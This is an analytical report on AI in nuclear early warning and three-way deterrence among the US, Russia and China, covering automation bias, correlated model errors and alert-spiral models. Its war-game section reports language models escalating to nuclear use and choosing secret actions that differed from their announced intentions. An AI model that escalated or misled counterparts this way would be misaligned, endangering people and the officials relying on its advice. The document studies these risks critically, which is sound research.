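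*A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and more reliable. It argues that automation, used properly, could also reduce accidents in nuclear operations and give leaders more time in a crisis.

People can also make a fatal mistake by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

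AI would probably save the most time after the first detection, which is already almost immediate. Software cannot help a ground radar detect a distant missile still below the horizon, but it could speed up comparing satellite and radar data, checking them against announced launches and preparing the briefing. If those steps took four minutes and AI did them in one, a president who now has six minutes to decide would have nine. In 1995, a program that automatically matched radar tracks with launch notices might have identified the Norwegian rocket within seconds, if someone had entered the notice.

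More time also allows more evidence to arrive. A tracked object may turn away, the predicted impact may not happen, or the other government may answer the telephone. This argument about time is the strongest part of the optimists' case, because the software only has to do routine work faster while people judge whether an attack is real.

### Testing for a war that has never happened

Warning software can learn from test launches, but nobody knows what the sensors would record during a large nuclear attack. The 99 per cent detection rate in the example would therefore be an estimate based on substitutes for data from a real attack.

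False alarms are easier to measure, but showing that they are very rare takes a lot of data. If a system runs for *n* hours without a false alarm, a common statistical rule lets testers be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n* per hour. To show that a system gives fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 hours, they would need 300,000 hours (about 34 years) without any. They could replay old recordings through new software much faster, but almost all those recordings come from peacetime, whereas in a crisis rivals might jam satellites, disperse launchers and fire conventional missiles.

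*A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes automation as often "brittle", meaning that it may work well in familiar conditions and fail suddenly in new ones. A person can draw on broader knowledge in a new situation, as Petrov did. He had probably never seen that pattern of sunlight either, but he knew enough about how countries start wars to doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles.

The Soviet Union also used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. They say this bias contributed to the scare of November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. Historians still disagree about how close the scare came to war. A modern program that used far more data could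 have the same problem.

An enemy could also deceive the software. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes how someone could make small changes to an image or signal that cause a neural network to misidentify it with high confidence, or corrupt the data from which the network learns. The base-rate example treats false alarms as accidents that happen at a steady rate. A deceiver would look for whatever the software relies on most, so a low error rate in testing would be a poor guide to how often deception would succeed. A rival would more likely try to hide a real attack than fake one, since few countries would want to convince an opponent that they had just fired at it. A third country might have other motives.

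The same study predicts that the countries most willing to accept these risks will be those that most fear losing their second-strike forces. These countries are also under the most pressure to fire their missiles before an attack destroys them, so they are the most likely to act on a doubtful alarm.

### Who gets the minutes saved?

Faster analysis helps a leader only if others don't use up the time it saves. In conventional war, the United States has used faster analysis to speed up its attacks. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, information that used to take hours or days reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes.

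A leader responding to a nuclear warning has less reason to hurry than a commander choosing targets, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline and answering early gains nothing. The greater danger is that planners would change procedures to use the time saved. They might drop a human check because the software had already done it. They might also adopt launch on warning because faster analysis left the leader enough time to decide, even though the country's forces had not previously required that decision.

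Schwartz and Horowitz also describe the worry that machines could act too fast for anyone to correct them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, although prices recovered. The comparison fits automated launch better than decision support, because the trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, while a warning program can only rush the people who read its output.

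### Do officers believe the machine?

Automation bias could undo the benefits of better warning if officers stopped questioning the software. The best recent evidence from a military group comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

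Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. Each person did this ten times, and in the five easier rounds they could see enough to check the advice.

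In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those figures are percentages of all such trials, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

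The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet its totals nearly equal the number of all easier trials with AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include many trials in which participants had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

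The cadets were about as likely to change their answers on advice from AI as on advice from a person. They changed them more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in training (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies.

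These results allow a rough estimate of whether automation bias would cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose officers wrongly accept 8 per cent of false alarms from an ordinary system and 16 per cent from one they consider well tested. If the better system cuts false alarms from 100 to 10, the number that officers accept falls from 8 to 1.6. They would have to accept 80 per cent of the better system's false alarms to cancel the gain. An aircraft quiz cannot show how officers would behave in a warning centre, but it showed no effect that large.

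Lack of practice may be a bigger problem. If false alarms occurred at the same rate in peacetime as in the example, a warning centre would have one about every 14 months with the current system and about every 11 years with the better one. Many officers would then finish their posting without having to decide that the machine was wrong, and training exercises would have to replace that experience.

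The cadet experiment had no opposing player, so it did not test how two or three rivals interact. The participants were early-career volunteers who received a small course bonus, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The experiment is better evidence of how training might reduce automation bias than of what a general or a president would do.

### When the machine makes the threat

*Out of the Loop* instead tests whether people are more likely to believe a nuclear threat if a machine would carry it out. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Some participants read that President Putin would decide whether to respond to such an attack with a nuclear weapon, and others read that an AI system would launch one automatically.

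Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on 800 British adults, then on about 1,060 more with milder wording, and finally on 117 members of the British Parliament. In the first study, people thought that automating the threat made nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely and an accidental launch about 13 points more likely.

The members of Parliament, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without automation, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. But they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing Russia's red line when the threat was automated.

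This experiment suggests why a government might remove the person who could catch a false alarm. If automation makes an opponent more likely to back down, a government may be tempted to adopt it despite the danger. The British public saw that danger, but the politicians, who have more influence over such decisions, did not rate it any higher than when a human decides to launch. The experiment did not measure automation bias or show anyone a false alarm, and it concerned automated launch, which goes well beyond decision support.

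### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in the role of national leaders. In one of the 2024 studies that started the debate, Rivera and colleagues had models run several invented countries. Most escalated unpredictably and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In another, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a war game between the United States and China. Later studies use newer models and more realistic choices.

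In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 two-player crisis games. Each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for battlefield targets. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

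Payne also included accidents, the game's closest equivalent to a false alarm. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the player had chosen. Only that player knew it was an accident, while the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate escalation. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe nuclear action below the highest level. Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

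GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is relevant to nuclear warning, where time is very short, but Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game outright. Real leaders have no such scoring system, and a nuclear "win" might leave them with a ruined country. The results show that these models would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded escalation, but not that they generally favour nuclear war.

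*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 written scenarios, each involving one or two countries. They varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

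Payne's 95 per cent is a share of whole games, while the 2 per cent from Jensen and colleagues is a share of single answers, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices in total by the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. Differences in rules, models and scenarios probably explain the rest of the gap.

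The most useful finding for decision support is that the models were inconsistent. When the same escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once could not tell that the next answer might be completely different.

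The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. The rate rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when sentences were added that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

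The language of the question can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine increasingly hostile rounds between two invented countries, only one of them nuclear-armed, and asked what the nuclear power should do in the tenth. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. American, Chinese and Russian officers would probably use software in three languages, so a test in English might miss how it would behave in Chinese or Russian.

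### Three players instead of two

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides a rare direct comparison of two-player and three-player games. Models repeatedly chose either to attack or to do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking while everyone else did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while someone else attacked. Four models each played 20 games of each version. War broke out in 52 of the 80 two-player games (65 per cent) and 65 of the 80 three-player games (81 per cent).

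Part of that increase comes from having one more player who might attack. If each model's players attacked independently, and just as readily as in the two-player games, war would have broken out in about 71 per cent of the three-player games. The extra player alone would therefore account for roughly 6 of the 16 percentage points. The other 10 suggest that models became more willing to attack when they faced two rivals, but most of those points came from one model, Anthropic's Sonnet, which went from no wars in 20 games to six.

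When Chupilkin let the players send each other public messages, war broke out in only 42.5 per cent of two-player games. He did not test messages with three players. The players had no nuclear weapons, no warning sensors and no way to retaliate after an attack. The game was designed to reward a surprise attack, which second-strike forces are supposed to deter. No player could stay out of the war and benefit from it. The result is weak evidence about nuclear deterrence, although it supports the worry that a third player makes restraint harder.

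None of these simulations can show how likely a real leader is to start a nuclear war. A model has no country, family or life to lose, and the reasons it writes are generated text rather than a record of fear or doubt. Payne suggests that the lack of human fear may be one reason the models used nuclear weapons so readily. Human players sometimes use them too. In one scenario from war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published in 2023, between 11 and 21 per cent of groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command chose a nuclear attack. The players were officers, officials and academics who also knew it was a game.

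Simulations are better evidence about the software itself. If a model gives inconsistent advice in a test, a military considering that version has good reason to expect the same in use. But developers replace models quickly, and a military system would have its own instructions and data, so each version would need separate tests.

Chupilkin's games also cannot show whether AI and a third power are more dangerous together than separately, because AI made every decision in both the two-player and three-player games. People would have to play the same games for comparison. A more direct test of false alarms would give officers the same mistaken warning with and without machine advice, first with one nuclear rival and then with two.

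## Can one alarm put all three countries on alert?

A false alarm is more dangerous if a rival goes on alert at the same time, because the rival's real preparations then seem to confirm the alarm. This can happen in two ways. A single cause, such as radio noise from the Sun or a false report that several agencies read, can mislead more than one country's warning system. Or one country can raise its alert and frighten another into doing the same, without any shared fault. Both produce correlated alerts, which coincide more often than they would by chance, but AI and the presence of a third power affect the two processes differently.

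### When one cause triggers several alarms

On 23 May 1967, a record burst of radio noise from the Sun disrupted all three American radars in Alaska, Greenland and England that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, recounts that the Americans took the interference for jamming, which Cold War commanders saw as a potential act of war. The air force readied its bombers for take-off. Solar forecasters at NORAD then persuaded senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause, and the bombers stayed on the ground. That took about ten minutes according to National Geographic, and up to an hour according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

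The three radars were thousands of kilometres apart, but they did not provide independent checks because they all worked on the same frequency and had the Sun in view. People watching the Sun provided the useful second opinion. If the bombers had taken off, the storm might have made it hard to recall them by radio, and their crews had trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled. The problem persisted beyond 1960s equipment. In July 2002, a NORAD radar site reported several incoming objects that were really interference from a solar flare.

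The 1967 solar radio burst shows how one cause can disrupt several sensors in one country's system. Misleading three countries is harder. Solar radio noise reaches only the daylight side of the Earth, and when the flares began at about 18:40 Greenwich time, it was late evening in Moscow and before dawn in Beijing. Radars in the far north are more exposed in summer, though, when the Sun does not set there.

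Even a rare shared cause can make simultaneous alarms much more likely. Suppose each of three countries has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week of a crisis. If the alarms are independent, the chance that two particular countries both have one in the same week is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that all three do is 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each country's alarms come from a cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each week, which leaves 0.9 per cent for each country's own faults:

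two countries: 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 930

three countries: 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00100, or about 1 in 1,000

Although nine-tenths of the alarms are still independent, a triple alarm is now about a thousand times as likely. The difference is even larger over shorter periods, because two unrelated alarms in the same week may be days apart. The chance that two independent alarms begin in the same hour of a given week is about 1 in 1.7 million, whereas a shared cause could set off both within minutes.

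The next table counts the weeks, out of 10,000, in which false alarms would coincide.

| Coincidence | All alarms independent | A tenth share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two countries, both have an alarm | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| Three countries, at least two have an alarm | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Three countries, all have an alarm | 0.01 | 10.0 |

If AI caused the shared tenth, it would add 9.8 weeks in which both countries had alarms in the two-country case, and 9.4 weeks in which at least two countries had alarms in the three-country case. By this measure, AI adds no more danger with three countries than with two, although the same fault would alarm three governments instead of two.

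The result changes if each pair of countries shares a different weakness, because three countries make three pairs. If each pair shared a tenth of its alarms through a different cause, at least two countries would have alarms in the same week in about 32 weeks out of 10,000. About 19 of those weeks would result from AI and the third power combined. The result therefore depends on whether AI would give all three countries the same weakness or give each pair its own.

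### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies.

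*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. Shared errors may explain only part of the gap between the vote and the best model, since several weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are unrelated.

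Those percentages do not apply directly to nuclear warning. If the question is whether an attack is under way and none is, the only wrong answer is yes, so any two systems that are both wrong will agree. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same occasion.

Some evidence on this comes from computer programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. In an older experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, people separately wrote programs to the same specification. Their programs also tended to fail on the same inputs, because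 people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

Forecasting world events is closer to judging a rival's intentions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Part of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would make identical errors whatever their reasoning.

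All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If American, Russian and Chinese software all overestimated the chance of an enemy attack in this way, each government would become too suspicious of the others at the same time. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

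Better models may not solve the problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The rest of each decision was more alike among the more capable models, and whether models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging the models' decisions would have removed only about half of this remaining variation, however many models were included.

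Similarity was harmless, and even useful, when the models had accurate information. In simulated markets, prices moved closer to true values as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But in markets where models did all the trading, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline when every model read the same eight comments falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high.

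During a military crisis, several governments' software could also pick up the same false story. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. If American, Chinese and Russian programs all collected such material, the three countries' intelligence agencies could reach the same false conclusion without sharing any software.

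Choosing different kinds of model helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, a sign of hidden similarities in how they write. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared modestly fewer wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

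### Would separate military systems share those mistakes?

All these studies tested language models, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold outside financial markets. Language models learn from much of the same public text, whereas software that detects missile launches would learn from secret recordings made by different satellites and radars, and each country would concentrate on its rivals' missiles. The three countries' launch-detection software is therefore likely to make less similar errors than language models do.

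The three countries' systems may still share some errors. Sunlight reflects off clouds in much the same way for everyone's satellites, and none of the three countries has recordings of a large nuclear attack. An enemy might also be able to fool several systems with the same trick. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the types of neural network in wide use in 2019 shared a weakness that lets false data deceive them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that data designed to fool one model can also fool another with a similar structure.

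Intelligence software is more likely than launch-detection software to make the same errors in different countries, because more of the material it uses is public. Three militaries could use different language models to summarise the same news reports, and those models would have learned from many of the same books and websites. The one-tenth share in the calculation is a guess, and it may be too high for detecting launches and too low for reading the news.

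The same mistake would also produce a different warning in each capital. If American and Russian software both misclassified an exercise as preparations to attack, each program would warn its own government about the other country. Each government would then see the other preparing for war, although neither had planned one.

### Russian help with China's warning system

Russia and China could have a more direct link, because Russia has helped China build its missile-warning system. President Putin announced the help on 3 October 2019, but few details are public. Dahlgren (2019), in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System*, wrote the next day that the terms were unknown. The head of the Russian company Vympel confirmed that it was working on simulations of a warning system. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich thought the help was "likely limited to consultancy services" and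 that any equipment would probably be ground radars or radar parts. Felgenhauer (2019), in *Russia Exports Its Missile Early-Warning Knowhow to China*, reported a $60 million contract for software and no immediate plan for a joint system.

Later accounts add little. *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle* (Luchina, 2025) treats the help as an established fact but cites a 2019 Russian newspaper report. There is newer evidence of cooperation in related areas. Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev obtained documents from Russian-Chinese military meetings in 2023 that cover joint work on air and missile defence, among other subjects (*Shooting Starlink*, 2026). Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025) reports an exercise in December 2025, a month after the two countries held talks on missile defence and strategic stability. This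 cooperation makes a shared warning system more plausible but does not show that one exists.

The danger of a shared alarm depends on what Russia supplied to China. Advice on where to put radars would create almost no shared risk. Common software could give both countries the same fault, but only if Russia uses the same code in its own system. A live exchange of warning data would be the strongest link, since a false track on a Russian radar could appear on Chinese screens within seconds. Stefanovich considered it quite possible that the two countries would work on ways to exchange such data, but there is no public evidence that they have begun to do so.

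Russia's help with China's missile warning system may also have made war less likely. In TASS's *China's new missile warning system to reduce probability of big war*, experts argued that the system would add to stability, and Felgenhauer writes that nuclear powers without reliable warning would be "blind" and often tempted to launch by mistake. But false alarms matter more once a country prepares to act on them. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the Pentagon's assessment that the missiles in China's new silos are "very likely intended" for firing back on early warning.

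### When one alert provokes another

Many of the steps that protect nuclear forces from an attack would also help a country prepare its own. Bombers that disperse are harder to destroy, and missile crews at full readiness can strike first or retaliate. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken warned that American and Soviet warning systems monitored each other so closely that an alert on one side could provoke an alert on the other, which the first side would then detect. He compared the danger to the summer of 1914, when each army mobilised partly because others were doing so.

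In *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), Scott Sagan of Stanford found that American leaders had less control over their nuclear alerts than they assumed. In 1960, for example, the defence secretary wanted a quiet rise in readiness during a failed summit in Paris, but commanders carried out the order in ways the public noticed. Sagan feared that two forces on alert at the same time could be even harder to manage. There are few cases to test this against, because the United States and the Soviet Union seldom raised their nuclear alerts together. When the United States went on alert in October 1973 to keep Soviet troops out of the Middle East, Soviet leaders chose not to respond with a nuclear alert.

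The best-known case involving three countries is from October 1969, when the United States and China went on alert five days apart, both with the Soviet Union in mind. President Nixon's secret alert over Vietnam began on 13 October and lasted until the end of the month. On 18 October, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered Chinese forces onto alert. Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet Union would use border talks, due to open in Beijing two days later, as cover for an attack.

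China and the United States seem to have acted for separate reasons, although the timing suggests a chain reaction, and there is no clear evidence that the Soviet Union answered the American alert with one of its own. In a 2003 study, Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri describe how Nixon also kept the purpose of the alert from the American commanders who carried it out. These officers were the best placed to notice a Soviet or Chinese reaction, but they did not know what reaction Nixon wanted.

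### A simple model of spreading alerts

A short equation shows why a third country could make such reactions more dangerous. Give each country an alert level of 1 in a crisis if it ignores what its rivals' forces are doing. Let g be the amount by which it raises its own level for each point of a rival's level:

alert level = 1 + g × (sum of the rivals' alert levels)

With two similar countries, each settles at an alert level of 1 ÷ (1 − g). With three that all react to one another, each settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 2g). If g is 0.4, the level is 1.67 with two countries and 5 with three.

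The increase builds up in rounds. Each of the three countries starts at 1, sees two rivals at 1 and rises to 1.8. Each then sees both rivals at 1.8 and rises to 2.44. Each increase is 80 per cent of the previous one, so the levels approach 5. With two countries, each increase is only 40 per cent of the previous one, so the increases soon become negligible.

Above a certain value of g, each increase in alert level is larger than the last, and the levels rise without limit. Real alert scales have a top level, so the countries would reach full readiness unless someone stepped in. The table also includes a triangle in which Russia and China react to the United States but ignore each other.

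| Arrangement | Level at g = 0.3 | Level at g = 0.4 | Unlimited spiral from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 1.43 | 1.67 | g = 1 |
| Three countries, all reacting to one another | 2.50 | 5.00 | g = 0.5 |
| Russia and China ignore each other: United States | 1.95 | 2.65 | g = 0.71 |
| Russia and China ignore each other: Russia or China | 1.59 | 2.06 | g = 0.71 |

If AI raises g from 0.3 to 0.4, the alert level rises by 0.24 with two countries and by 2.5 with three that all react to one another. The difference, about 2.26, is a joint effect of AI and the third country. If AI instead lowers g from 0.4 to 0.3, the alert level falls by the same amounts, so three countries benefit much more than two.

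The case in which Russia and China ignore each other is closer to their present relationship. Luchina describes them as partners facing a common rival and calls deterrence between them "purely hypothetical". Even so, an alarm in one can affect the other through the United States. Suppose a false alarm raises China's starting level by one point, with g at 0.4. The United States reacts to China, Russia and China react to the United States, and the reactions continue until the levels settle. The American level ends up 0.59 higher and the Russian level 0.24 higher, although Russia does not react to China directly. If all three reacted to one another, the same false alarm would raise the American and Russian levels by 1.43 each.

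Russia and China might still react to each other's alerts even if they became closer partners. If China passed Russia a false warning, Russian leaders might raise their alert level because they trusted China, just as they might if they feared it. Sharing data could also help correct the error, if Russian radars showed that nothing was coming.

### What the model assumes

The large effect of a third country depends on each government reacting to a second rival as strongly as it did to the first. Suppose instead that each government has a fixed amount of attention to split between its rivals, so that g is 0.4 for a lone rival but 0.2 for each of two. The level among three countries is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1.67, the same as with two. This is a numerical version of Deutsch and Singer's argument about divided attention.

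If AI removed that limit on attention, g would return to 0.4 for each rival and the alert level would rise from 1.67 to 5. The same software would make no difference between two countries, because a lone rival already had the government's full attention, so the whole increase would be a joint effect. How realistic this is depends on what was scarce before. Warning satellites already watch launches from many countries, but the supply of analysts who can read Chinese or interpret an unusual Russian exercise is limited.

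The equation also assumes that countries always respond to an alert by raising their own. Soviet restraint in 1973 suggests that a government may sometimes see a rival's alert as a reason to be careful. If each country became calmer as its rivals' alerts rose, a third power would make a crisis slightly safer. With g at −0.2, for example, the level would be 0.83 with two countries and 0.71 with three.

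Secure second-strike forces should keep g low, since a country that can retaliate after being hit has less reason to match every move. Governments may also ignore small changes and react sharply to large ones, which a single value of g cannot represent. Nobody has measured g, and the 1969 and 1973 cases are too few and too different to estimate it from. The equation is useful for comparing two countries with three, but not for estimating how likely either arrangement is to end in war.

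### Would AI monitoring make countries react more or less?

AI could raise or lower g. We can treat g as the share of a rival's alert activity that a country detects, multiplied by how strongly it responds. A country that detects half of the activity and responds with a strength of 0.8 has a g of 0.4. If AI raises the share detected to 90 per cent and the response strength stays the same, g becomes 0.72. At that value, two countries would settle at an alert level of about 3.6, but with three countries, alert levels would rise without limit, even if Russia and China ignored each other.

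The same software might also identify most of the extra activity as routine or defensive. If that cut the strength of the response from 0.8 to 0.3, g would fall to 0.27 despite the better detection, and the level would be about 1.4 with two countries and 2.2 with three. To offset nearly doubling what a government sees, the software would have to almost halve the response, to about 0.44.

AI will probably get better at detecting military movements before it gets better at explaining them, because detection is easier. A program can learn what a bomber on a runway looks like from thousands of images, but it has few examples of crises in which historians later established why the bombers moved. In 1969, for example, Soviet leaders could not have learned what Nixon wanted just by seeing more American bombers.

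Software that mistakes an ordinary exercise for an alert makes a government react to something its rival has not done. In the model, this raises the starting level above 1. If it rose to 1.2 for every country, the final level would go from 1.67 to 2 with two countries, and from 5 to 6 with three.

Faster reactions leave leaders less time to find out what is happening, even if g stays the same. With three countries and g at 0.4, five rounds of reaction raise each country's alert level from 1 to about 3.7. If governments need six hours to notice and answer one another's moves, that takes 30 hours. If AI cuts each round to an hour, it takes five. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" design, in which unusual data would make a warning system slow down instead of issuing a faster alert. This would give leaders time to call one another between rounds, although a country that relied on launch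 on warning might refuse to accept the delay.

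## Could a country retaliate against the wrong attacker?

A government with two major nuclear rivals could misidentify which one attacked it and retaliate against the other.

### Which attacks are easy to trace?

Missiles launched from silos are the easiest to trace, because the three powers know roughly where one another's silo fields are. Nobody would mistake a large attack from silos in Siberia for a Chinese one. Under the American warning instruction that Hayes analysed, satellite coverage of a region counts as fully working only if two sensors can see all of it from different angles, which helps operators locate a launch.

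A submarine launch is harder to trace, because a satellite can show where a missile left the water but not whose submarine fired it. The instruction's script for reporting regional launches includes the "nearest country of launch origin", but the country nearest a launch at sea may have had nothing to do with it. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn (1962) asked how a country should react if missiles from submarines destroyed two of its cities. He presumed that the country could not tell which of several others was responsible.

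Investigators would have more evidence today. The missile's heat and flight path may indicate its type, navies may know where some submarines were, and fallout can hold clues to the warhead's design. Hayes notes that American sensors for detecting nuclear explosions can also help identify the attacker. But most of this evidence would arrive after the missile had landed.

In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a missile appears over the Pacific less than 20 minutes from the central United States, and nobody can be sure who launched it (Knox, *Five Things to Know Before Watching A House of Dynamite*, 2025). NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, calls the scenario plausible in *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE* and adds that cyber and other new technologies could conceal a missile's origin. Michigan Public's *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong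 (and right)* (2025) says a lone missile out of nowhere is probably not the most realistic way for a nuclear attack to begin.

Attacks on warning satellites may leave even less evidence. A satellite can stop working because of a weapon, a hacker, a piece of debris or a broken part, and nobody can easily inspect it. In a scenario from RAND, a Russian satellite detects a flare that might be sunlight on clouds, reports it, and is then destroyed by orbital debris. Russian officers have to decide whether the satellite detected American missiles and whether someone sabotaged it. The scenario has only one suspect, but the officers would have to consider two if China could also have disabled the satellite.

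Intruders in a command network can hide their identity most easily, because they can work through computers in other countries and copy other hackers' tools. Even when the victim identifies them, it may not know whether they were collecting information or preparing to cut the links to its nuclear forces.

### A missile that crosses a third country

A country can also correctly identify who launched a missile but mistake its target. Defense One's *If North Korea Fires an ICBM, the US Might Have to Shoot* (2017) explains that a North Korean missile heading for the United States would probably fly over the far north. Interceptors launched from Alaska might therefore meet it within range of Russian radars, or over Russia. The United States might fire four or more interceptors at each missile, so Russian officers could see several American rockets heading toward Russia.

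Joshua Pollack, a nuclear weapons researcher, warned that the interceptors' most likely route led "into the teeth of the Russian early warning net". In The National Interest's *Why Russia Should Fear North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missiles*, he adds that entering Russian airspace probably matters less than crossing the radars' line of sight. An early shot over Siberia may give interceptors in California a second chance if Alaska's miss. George Lewis of Cornell University thought a later shot might be more effective, because the interceptor would approach its target more slowly and have more time to manoeuvre.

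Others thought the danger was small. Thomas Karako of CSIS told Defense One that Russians, when they are honest, do not see the interceptors as a serious threat to their deterrent. Karako's point addresses Russia's long-term fears, but not how a duty officer would interpret several unexpected tracks. The analyst Pavel Podvig addressed that question more directly in PONARS Eurasia's *Podvig*, where he said there was no reason to think Russia would have trouble identifying the threat.

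Podvig's view is more reassuring if Russia also sees the North Korean missile. According to The Daily Beast's *How a North Korean Missile Could Accidentally Trigger a U.S.-Russia Nuclear War*, Russia missed a North Korean space launch in 2009 and later built a new radar to cover the area better. If Russian officers saw the interceptors but not their target, they would lack the most obvious innocent explanation for the launch.

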